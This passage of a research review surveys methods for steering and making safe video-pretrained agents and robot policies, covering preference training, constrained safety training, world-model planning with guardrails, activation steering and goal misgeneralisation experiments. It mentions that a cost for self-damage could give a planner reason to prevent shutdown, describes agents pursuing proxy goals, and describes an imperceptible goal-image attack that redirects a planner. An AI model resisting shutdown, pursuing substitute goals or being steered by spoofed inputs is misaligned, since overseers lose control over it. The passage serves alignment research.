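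The researchers fixed the imbalance by adding a stage before the training with rewards, in which the policy copied the fifth of the recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. For the right pad, nearly all of these runs must also have started on the left. The policy presumably learned a general tendency to head for that pad, which gave the rewards some behavior to reinforce when the agent started on the other side. After the same day of training as before, the agent nearly always reached whichever pad the researchers had chosen.

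This steering problem was relatively easy because the agent had three possible targets, the island never changed, and a program could measure success exactly. The researchers still expected the wrong result. They had taken care to balance the 300 demonstrations across the pads, but not across combinations of pad and starting point. A developer who thought to count these combinations in the recorded runs could have forecast the failure before the training with rewards began. But an office or a kitchen has many more factors to combine. Twenty factors with two values each give over a million combinations, and the developer would have to know which of them matter.

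The episode also supports Standard Intelligence's proposal to study steering in small environments. Because the environment was simple, the researchers could find the cause by plotting the runs on a map and then test their explanation with a second experiment.

The experiments did not test whether the steering holds anywhere else. Training and testing used the same launch island, starting points and character. A program took the place of human raters, who would have been less consistent. An agent that always reaches the right pad may be heading for the pad or for some landmark behind it. Distinguishing the two would require moving the pad or the landmark, as experiments on goal misgeneralisation do.

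### Human judges in 3D worlds

Earlier projects did use people's judgements. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained an agent in a simulated playhouse, where a person asked it questions or told it to do things such as put a tissue roll in the bath. The agent first learned to copy how people had behaved with each other there. Whole sessions were hard to compare because two five-minute sessions rarely contained the same requests, so the judges marked moments in a recording when the agent made progress or went wrong.

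The reward model learns from each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same session, using a Bradley–Terry-type loss. If U(t) is its score for the session up to time t, the agent's reward at each step is U(t + 1) − U(t), the model's estimate of how much the session has just improved. In live sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% as often as a human player in the same position. Other agents trained on programmed rewards for six fixed tasks did well on those tasks but badly with people.

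This took 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions. Abramson and colleagues also call their reward model "local", meaning that it is useful only for judging behaviour close to the current policy's. As training changes the agent, people have to judge its new behaviour and the researchers have to update the reward model. In a small tower-building trial, two rounds of this produced an agent that scored higher than people. A general learner would keep developing new behaviour after training, so people may never be able to stop judging it.

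Abramson and colleagues also note that judges tend to mark what looks good or bad at that moment, so an agent may learn to avoid a step that looks like a setback even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

Robot developers also have trouble comparing a robot's attempts at a task. *GRAPE* (2024) learns from successful and failed attempts, but *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) considers it infeasible in real settings because it needs pairs of attempts made under the same conditions. The 2025 paper's method learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot.

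The MineRL BASALT competitions tested human feedback in Minecraft. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) explains that the organisers deliberately chose tasks without a reward function. One was to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. In 2022, entrants could start from VPT, so this was an early attempt to steer an agent pretrained on video. Human judges compared recordings of the agents, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the resulting scores:

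| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert people | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winner: VPT with hand-written rules and object detectors | 0.73 |
| VPT fine-tuned on demonstrations (the organisers' baseline) | −0.32 |
| KAIROS: demonstrations and preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt: demonstrations and preferences | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

Neither team that worked with preferences beat plain cloning, and the winners got ahead by coding in their own knowledge of the tasks. But the organisers allowed only ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one graphics card, and KABasalt also struggled with incompatible software. The result shows how hard the method was to get working in 2022, but it is weak evidence of what the method could do with more resources.

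### Steering a robot towards behaviour it rarely shows

Jelley and colleagues had their agent settle on one of three things it already did. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, asked whether preferences can also lead a robot policy to behaviour that it almost never shows at first, such as carrying an object much higher. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The policy makes 30 to 50 attempts at the task.
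2. A user picks out the best ones, such as those that lifted the object highest. In the simulated tests, a formula did this.
3. The policy learns to imitate all the successful attempts so far in one mode, and only the preferred ones in another.
4. The next policy combines the two modes and exaggerates the difference between them.

In idealised form, the new probability of an attempt τ is

p_w(τ) ∝ p(τ) · (p(τ | preferred) / p(τ))^w,

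where w sets the amount of exaggeration. With w = 1, the policy simply imitates the preferred attempts. The main experiments used w = 5, so if a kind of attempt is twice as common among the preferred ones as overall, its weight grows by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. The next round therefore contains some attempts that go further than any before, and the user can pick those.

After training on 150 judged attempts, a real robot arm carried a cube at a height of 19.8 centimetres, up from 10.7. In separate runs, the same method almost halved the time the task took and made the robot throw the cube 4.5 times as far. Success rates mostly stayed above 90%. In simulation, a different method repeatedly trained the policy to copy the preferred attempts, much like the stage Jelley and colleagues added. It hardly changed behaviour when the goal was far from what the policy already did, but worked about as well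 as the new method when the goal was to make the policy more reliable at something it could already do.

The strongest steering lowered success rates, to roughly 30% in one simulated task where the original policy's attempts had been almost identical, with a spread of about 1%. Rho and colleagues tested whether this lack of variety caused the drop. They trained two policies, each on 100 demonstrations of carrying a bowl at an average height of 15 centimetres. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres in one set and from 14 to 16 in the other. When both policies were then steered with preferences for greater height, the one trained on the more varied demonstrations reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded in over 85% of attempts. The other reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded only about half the time.

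Results with the right-hand jumppad suggested the same effect, and this controlled comparison confirms it. The effect may even be a reason to pretrain on video, because a policy that has copied many people doing a task in many ways should be easier to steer afterwards. But a program generated the varied demonstrations in this test, so nobody has shown that variety in video has the same benefit.

*PrefPI* describes its results as out of distribution in the sense that the behaviour is new, but the scene and the task stayed the same throughout. The results therefore don't show whether a robot that has learned to lift cubes high enough to clear an obstacle would also do so in a different kitchen.

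### Safety training, and what happens when the colours change

Robot policies need separate training and tests for safety because a policy can succeed at its task and still act unsafely. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether simulated robots pressed too hard on things, knocked other objects aside or tilted what they were carrying. All 15 policies that succeeded at over 90% of tabletop tasks broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of attempts. In kitchen scenes, 38% to 56% of successful attempts were unsafe. Some of the limits are strict, such as the one against moving a neighbouring object by more than five millimetres.

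Much of this harm probably comes from clumsiness. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) finds that stronger policies also tend to be safer. For one of the better models, 29% of failed attempts were unsafe, compared with 54% for a simpler cloned policy. Improving a policy's abilities should reduce harm from clumsiness even if its goals stay the same.

Preference training can also help. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train the vision-language-action model π0.5 with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts without a separate reward model. The share of safe attempts in one group of tabletop tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

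Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, took a different approach, in which safety is a limit on what the policy may do to earn its reward. The policy learns to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *c* the cost of unsafe events such as collisions, and *d* a budget for that cost. In practice, the policy maximises r − λc, and training raises the penalty λ whenever the average cost is over budget. The limit applies to the average, so a policy can meet it and still cause an occasional serious accident.

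According to Zhang and colleagues, the safe behaviour also generalises robustly to conditions outside the training data. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tested this by changing the colours and lighting of simulated scenes, with no further training. They compared SafeVLA's method with their own, and the table shows the average safety cost per attempt:

| Task | SafeVLA, familiar look | SafeVLA, new colours and lighting | ShieldVLA, familiar look | ShieldVLA, new colours and lighting |
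|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot, navigation | 14.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Household robot, navigation | 1.82 | 3.27 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| Household robot, fetching objects | 8.98 | 12.66 | 5.50 | 7.18 |

SafeVLA's cost rose by 41% to 80% when only the visual appearance of the environment changed. For the wheeled robot, the cost ended slightly above the 22.2 recorded in familiar conditions by a policy with no safety training, so most of the benefit may have disappeared. The same training method held up much better in household navigation, where the cost nearly doubled but stayed far below the 13.2 of the policy with no safety training.

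SafeVLA's success rates fell by only three or four percentage points, but Tayal and Nambi count an attempt as successful only if the robot reaches the target without any violation. The extra violations must therefore have occurred largely in attempts that would have counted as failures anyway. Because the figures don't show how often the robot still reached its target, they aren't clear evidence that ability carried over while safety did not.

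ShieldVLA is based on an estimate of whether the robot can still avoid trouble from where it is. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The estimate is

V(s) = max_π min_t γᵗ ℓ(sₜ),

the worst moment in the best future still open to the robot. A vision-language model supplies the margins by rating camera frames for dangers such as a nearby obstacle. Where the estimate is comfortably positive, training rewards only progress on the task, and elsewhere it only pushes the robot back towards safety.

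This gave lower costs in every condition, but the wheeled robot's cost still rose by 55%, the same proportion as SafeVLA's. In household navigation, ShieldVLA became safer when the scene looked unfamiliar. Tayal and Nambi explain that the safety estimate becomes more conservative under visual uncertainty, which steers the robot into recovery sooner. But they also say that the estimate is used only in training, and the finished policy runs without it. The improvement therefore remains unexplained, and until it is explained, developers have no grounds for expecting it in other buildings.

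Safety also depends on the type of change. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), unfamiliar objects raised π0.5's collision rate only slightly, from 2.7% to 3.3%. Rearranging the whole scene made the robot less safe, though it remained fairly good at its tasks.

Developers do better when they can identify the shortcut they are worried about, as with the shuffled keys in Game-TARS. *SALSA*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, gives another example, in robots that move among pedestrians. The policy's internal features already contained social information that it wasn't using to choose actions. The researchers connected those features more directly to the actions, then trained the policy on pairs of scenes that contrast people with objects. Its accuracy on such contrasts rose from 53% to 93%, and with additional training to anticipate collisions, near-collisions fell by 86%.

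### Safety training with predicted video

Some developers now use video prediction for this kind of training. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a video world model, which estimates both progress and collision risk for each course of action. The robot can then learn from simulated accidents. As with Dreamer 4, though, the policy also learns from any incorrect predictions the world model makes.

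*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a world-action model. A separate world model predicts what the policy's motor commands would do. The policy earns more reward when the predicted outcome matches its own visual plan and when it resembles a picture of the goal. Training updates only the part of the policy that produces the commands, and the part that generates the plan stays frozen. The method needs no attempts on a real robot and no human labels, so it could be cheap to use on a large scale. It makes the robot better at carrying out its visual plan, which, as with DreamZero, helps only if the plan serves the right goal.

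## Setting the goal at run time

Demonstrations, preferences and rewards all build the goal into a policy's weights, so a developer who wants a different goal has to train the policy again. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and supply the goal while the agent is running. The goal can be an instruction, a function that a planner tries to minimise, or a direct change to the network's internal activity. These methods would suit a general learner, whose developers cannot list its tasks in advance.

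### Teaching VPT to follow instructions

VPT's policy took in only past frames, and the preliminary version that also received captions tended to ignore them. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, got VPT to follow instructions with a single round of fine-tuning that cost $60 in computing. They relied on MineCLIP, an existing model that turns a short Minecraft clip or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a goal code here. Clips and texts that match get similar codes. Most of the fine-tuning data needed no written instructions:

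1. Pick a random moment in a recording, such as one where the player has just dug up some dirt.
2. Compute the goal code of the 16 frames that end there, which is less than a second of play.
3. Attach this code to the steps that led up to the moment, as if the player had been aiming for it.
4. Train the policy to predict the recorded actions from the frames and the attached code.

This is called hindsight relabelling. The attached goal may not be what the player wanted. For example, a player who dug up dirt while looking for coal is labelled as having wanted dirt. But the policy still learns which actions lead to which results. A small second network translates a user's text into a goal code. It was trained on about 2,000 clips with written descriptions, plus some machine-written instructions.

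Even after this training, the policy often ignored the code and did what players usually do. The researchers therefore exaggerated the code's influence:

score(a) = (1 + λ) · f(a | o, z) − λ · f(a | o),

where *f* is the policy's raw score for action *a*, *o* the frames so far and *z* the goal code. With λ = 5, an action that scores 2 with the code and 1 without it ends up at 7, while an action that scores 3 either way stays at 3. *PrefPI* later used the same trick to exaggerate a robot's preferred behaviour. It made STEVE-1 collect 15 times as much wood.

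With suitable instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without instructions, and it reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. It almost never built a tower or made planks when researchers gave it the whole task at once. When they gave it one step at a time, it built the tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%. Results also depended on wording. "Get dirt" produced 9 blocks on average, while a longer string of near-synonyms produced 27.

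The agent was given the goal of building a tower through a clip of somebody building one out of logs. After enough training, it sometimes gathered logs before building a small tower, without being told to. Lifshitz and colleagues think the clip is the likely reason, since it could mean that the user wanted any tower or specifically a wooden one. This ambiguity began to matter only once the agent was good enough to gather logs first.

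### Instructions that hardly affect the robot

Current world-action models accept instructions written in ordinary sentences, including some that their robot data never covered. But DreamZero's and FLUX 3 Action's scores on new instructions don't show how much the robots relied on the instructions, because the scene alone often suggests what to do.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) separated the effects of the instruction and the scene on vision-language-action models by changing only the instruction. On simulated tasks where the objects made the goal fairly obvious, the models OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded in 96% and 32% of attempts with no instruction. On tasks where the scene left the goal open, these rates fell to 12% and 6%. When instructed *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

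The instruction did reach the network. A simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy. But the models made little use of the instruction when the scene already suggested a task. World-action models could easily have the same weakness, because they learn from similar recordings, in which the instruction rarely contradicts the scene, but Grant and colleagues did not test any.

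### Planning towards a picture of the goal

When an agent plans with a world model, it scores the predicted results with a formula that includes the goal, so no policy has to learn the goal.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta built such a planner. They pretrained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict abstract features of the hidden parts of clips. Then they froze the network and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to forecast how those features change when the arm moves. The recordings included failures and had no rewards or task labels.

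To set a goal, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then works as follows:

1. It converts the current camera image and the goal picture into features.
2. It samples 800 possible movements at random.
3. It predicts the features that each movement would lead to and measures their distance from the goal's features.
4. It samples new movements around the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds.
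5. The arm makes the chosen movement, and planning starts again from a new camera image.

The cost of a sequence of *T* actions is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where *P* is the predictor, *s* the arm's position, *z* the features of the current image and *z_g* those of the goal picture. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

The real lists have about 360,000 entries, but suppose they had three and the goal was (6, 2, 1). If moving left should lead to (5, 2, 1), its distance from the goal is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If moving right should lead to (3, 2, 2), its distance is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, so the arm moves left. A different goal picture would change the goal's numbers, and the same planner might then move the arm right.

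Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that were missing from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a cloned policy that also takes pictures as goals:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
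| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning by predicting abstract features was much more practical than planning by generating video. It took 16 seconds per action, while planning with Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object.

The planner still needed a lot of help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, and limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. Setting goals with pictures is also awkward, because it's hard to photograph a result that nobody has produced yet.

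### LeCun's proposal: guardrails in the objective

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants to make agents safe through this kind of planning. He argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that fine-tuning a language model on expert answers can't cover the endless variety of unusual questions. In slides for a talk (LeCun, 2024), he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

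The design gives the planner two kinds of cost. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise dangerous states on the way there. Earlier slides (LeCun, 2023) define guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". In the slides for his April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, the guardrails apply at every predicted step. In simplified form, the planner minimises

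C_task(z_T) + Σₜ Σᵢ λᵢ · Gᵢ(zₜ),

where *zₜ* is the predicted state at step *t*, *Gᵢ* measures how badly that state breaks rule *i*, and λᵢ is the weight of the rule. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a knife, and a guardrail adds 1,000 whenever the blade would come within 30 centimetres of a person. A plan with a task cost of 2 that passes close to someone then costs 1,002, so it loses to a detour with a task cost of 5.

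For longer tasks, LeCun proposes several levels of planning, each of which sets sub-goals for the level below and has its own guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that one part of the cost would be hard-wired and another would be trained to predict the hard-wired part's future values.

If this worked, it would answer part of Byrnes's worry that a search for results leaves out human decency, because the limits would be in the objective and would also apply to tasks the system hadn't been trained for. Developers could read the objective and change it without retraining, but they would still have to choose the right costs. Meta AI's examples include a cost for damage to the agent, which could give a capable planner a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Nobody has a formula for harms such as humiliating someone, so developers would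 need to train a network to recognise them. Getting that network to generalise correctly would be another alignment problem.

### Costs that measure the wrong thing

Even a simple cost only works if the model's features represent what the cost is supposed to measure. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tested this in two simulated navigation tasks by placing a ball at every allowed position and comparing the real image with the goal picture, so prediction errors played no part. The cost still often favoured a position that looked similar to the goal but was on the wrong side of a wall.

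For example, suppose the features are the ball's coordinates. The ball is at (4, 1), the goal is at (6, 1), and the wall between them has a doorway higher up. The ball's distance from the goal is 2 + 0 = 2. Moving towards the doorway, to (4, 3), increases the distance to 2 + 2 = 4, so a planner that looks only one move ahead stays where it is. Looking further ahead can show that the detour leads to the goal, but it also gives the planner more sequences to search and lets prediction errors build up. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found a similar problem in a simple two-room world, where distance between features matched real distance only near the goal.

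Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious fault in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. Another network may read an object's position accurately from the features, even though the position hardly affects the distance between one set of features and another. A planner could then rate a plan highly even if it leaves the object in the wrong place. Hu and colleagues trained the features so that distances between them matched distances in the quantities that matter for the task, which raised success rates. This method requires developers to know in advance which quantities matter.

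Guardrails have the same weakness. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes dangers that the robot's sensors can't detect from dangers that they can detect but the model can't predict. An ordinary camera, for example, may not show that a pan is hot. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe state and a dangerous one have nearly the same features, a filter strict enough to block the dangerous one will also block the safe one.

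The best results come from translating the features back into physical quantities. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained additional models to estimate the robot's movement and the location of unsafe areas, then rejected plans that came too close to those areas after allowing for uncertainty. The robot succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts, depending on the test, and they observed no violations. They also prove that a plan will probably stay within the limits. The proof assumes, roughly, that the robot meets situations like those used to calibrate the system, and developers can't assume this about a general learner.

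An unauthorized person can also supply the goal at run time. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) made changes to a goal picture that people could not see, causing an unmodified planner to push a block to a different place.

### When more planning makes the plan worse

A planner can only compare predicted costs. If *C* is a plan's true cost and *e* is the model's error, the planner minimises *C* + *e*. It therefore favours both good plans and bad plans whose cost the model underestimates, and a longer search finds more of both.

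Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. In one simulated task, the agent had to get through a door between two rooms:

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the search. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

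Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the loss in the door task from 52% to 37%. The restriction made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The predicted cost was also barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working.

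Some of the trouble in the door task came from faulty position labels in the training data. Tian and colleagues found a fix that changes neither the labels nor the world model. A small inverse dynamics model infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model fine-tuned on corrected labels.

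Tian and colleagues did not test V-JEPA 2's planner, which replans after every movement. Replanning should correct some mistakes, but it comes too late if the first movement does the damage. Tian and colleagues measured success, not safety, but the same reasoning applies to guardrails because a long search will also find plans whose danger the model underestimates. A guardrail is therefore only as reliable as the world model's predictions for the unusual plans that the planner finds, and a more powerful planner will find more of them.

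### Editing a policy's internal activity

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another while it runs. Activation steering changes some of them during the run, as researchers had earlier done to redirect a small network that solved mazes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the first such method for vision-language-action models. Part of each layer computes

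Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ,

where *fᵢ(x)* is the activity of neuron *i* for input *x*, and *wᵢ* is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes. Because these policies start from a language model, researchers can check which words each *wᵢ* makes more likely. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow" and held their activity at a fixed value.

In simulation, editing the "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than editing the "slow" ones. On a real arm, editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, but editing the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results similar to no edit. The speed test on the arm compared only the movements that the model output, because the robot carried out the unedited ones. The edits still had more effect than adding the same words to the instruction.

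Stronger edits can ruin the task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that strong fixed edits cut success on simulated tasks from 71% to 27% when they were meant to raise the arm, and to 1.8% when they were meant to speed it up. Babu and colleagues therefore let a controller adjust the strength of the edit as the robot moved. This kept success at 71% to 76%, but it hardly steered the robot. With their best controller, the average speed stayed at 14.2 centimetres per second, although the target was 30. On another simulated benchmark, the trade-off was better:

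| Speed steering | Average speed (cm/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40% |
| Strong fixed edit | 25.2 | 15% |
| Simple feedback controller | 18.9 | 46% |
| Controller trained with rewards | 21.4 | 49% |

The controller in the last row needs separate training for every task, which gives up much of the advantage of steering at run time.

Height and speed only affect how a robot does its task. To change the task itself, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and injected them when the robot was given another. The robot followed the first task's movements 99.6% of the time, but the activations carried a path rather than a goal. In tests on a real robot, the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. Its gripper closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there.

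The recordings came from the part of π0.5 that generates movements. By contrast, in four of the five models, editing the part that processes images and language made the robot pursue the right goal without any instruction. A developer therefore has to know where the network represents the goal, and a test in which nothing moves would not reveal a mistake.

Häon and colleagues rely on the vocabulary that the policy inherited from a language model to find neurons. A policy built on a video generator doesn't output words, so developers would need another method, such as comparing its activations during slow and fast movements. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) studies activation steering as a way to make such models more robust.

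### Letting a language model choose the goals

Lifshitz and colleagues suggested putting a language model in charge of STEVE-1, and Black Forest Labs has since combined a reasoning model with FLUX 3 Action. The formula for a cloned policy also describes such a hybrid once the user's request, *c*, is added:

π(a | o, c) = Σ_g p(g | o, c) · p(a | o, g),

where *g* is now a sub-goal. The language model supplies p(g | o, c), the choice that a cloned policy takes from the habits of the people on screen. Handing that choice to a language model is a real improvement, because developers can use the alignment methods they already have and can often read the model's reasoning.

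The controller supplies p(a | o, g), so it determines everything the sub-goal doesn't specify. If the sub-goal is to bring a glass of water, the controller determines how fast to move and whether to carry the glass over someone's laptop. The language model could add "do not go near the laptop", but a controller like π0.5 might ignore the "not". It would be safer for the language model to describe where to go, one step at a time, and check the camera after each step.

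Both parts therefore need aligning. The language model has to choose acceptable goals, and the controller has to carry them out with care and stop when told to. The importance of aligning the controller depends largely on how long it works between instructions. If it gets a new instruction every second, the language model makes most of the decisions, but if it spends an hour on "tidy the flat", it makes most of them itself. The general learner Standard Intelligence envisions would be closer to the second case, because it would learn to use unfamiliar devices on its own, and a language model that has no information about how a device works can't spell out the safe steps.

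## What small environments have shown about goals outside training

An agent's behaviour reveals its goal only when the intended goal and the alternatives require different actions. Such situations can be hard to construct or even recognise in an office or a kitchen, but in a small game researchers can create one by moving a single object, then repeat the test thousands of times.

### The coin at the end of the level

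The original example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the coin was always at the far right during training, next to a wall. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

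When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level. The reward was correct, so improving it would not have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

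A small change in training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin far more reliably. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. The original levels already varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to handle new levels but did not correct its goal. For that, it needed levels where the coin was not at the end. More footage would therefore improve a video learner's goals only if it happened to include cases where the intended goal and the things that usually accompany it are separated.

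The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest scores to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to those scores. The agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards, so a developer who used the critic to identify the agent's goal would have got it wrong.

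The researchers also propose a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability. It compares two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes in a new situation:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

One test for goal misgeneralisation compares two numbers calculated from an agent's path. The first adds up how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing each possible goal, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand. The second does the same for policies that follow fixed rules without pursuing anything. If the agent earns little reward and the first number is larger, its goal has misgeneralised. In a simple grid, researchers calculated a probability of over 99.9% that the path came from a goal-directed agent when the agent walked to the goal's old position, and under 7% when another agent got stuck after its starting point changed. The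 calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where nobody can list all the possible goals.

### Two goals in one network

The same project trained agents to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the resulting networks. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

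Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Predicting that the agent would always go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route, so cheese just behind a wall seems to attract the agent even when the route to it is long. The network apparently has more than one goal, and its surroundings influence which one it pursues.

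Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect everywhere, so other parts of the network must track it too.

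Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the agent to it, while subtracting that vector did nothing. The researchers had not expected the two vectors to behave differently. They could alter the agent's goals without retraining it, but they had to try each edit to learn what it would do.

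### Why an average can hide the wrong goal

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the task is harder or when such exceptions, where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behavior, are rarer.

Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese scores at least 0.99 on average. Training never quite reaches the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well produce this agent. If the cheese is almost never in the corner after release, the same agent will score close to zero. The paper's first theorem generalises this example by proving that maximising average reward permits the wrong goal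 when situations that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will produce a wrong goal.

The alternative is to train on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level and *V* the expected score. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of about 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, and it makes no difference how rare such mazes are.

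This works because the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has no regret anywhere. If training gets within 0.01 of that ideal, the agent's regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 in every level that training could in principle have chosen, including any such level it meets after release.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with regret-based methods in three small grid worlds, varying the share of telling levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training drew levels at random. The regret-based methods stored the levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible performance and trained on them repeatedly. One of these methods, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to create similar ones.

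When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels put the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels did so, and some needed fewer. In a second environment, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1% of levels to separate the two, so the required share depends on the task.

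In the third world, which proved harder, the agent had to collect keys and open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Typical training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the telling levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the wrong goal would keep collecting keys it had no use for. One version of ACCEL did worse here than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far, and because the agent rarely did well in the telling levels by chance, its regret there looked small. When a separate algorithm computed the true best score, ACCEL worked at every nonzero share of telling levels that the researchers tested. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, it could succeed even when the original levels included no telling ones, but only if its edits could create them.

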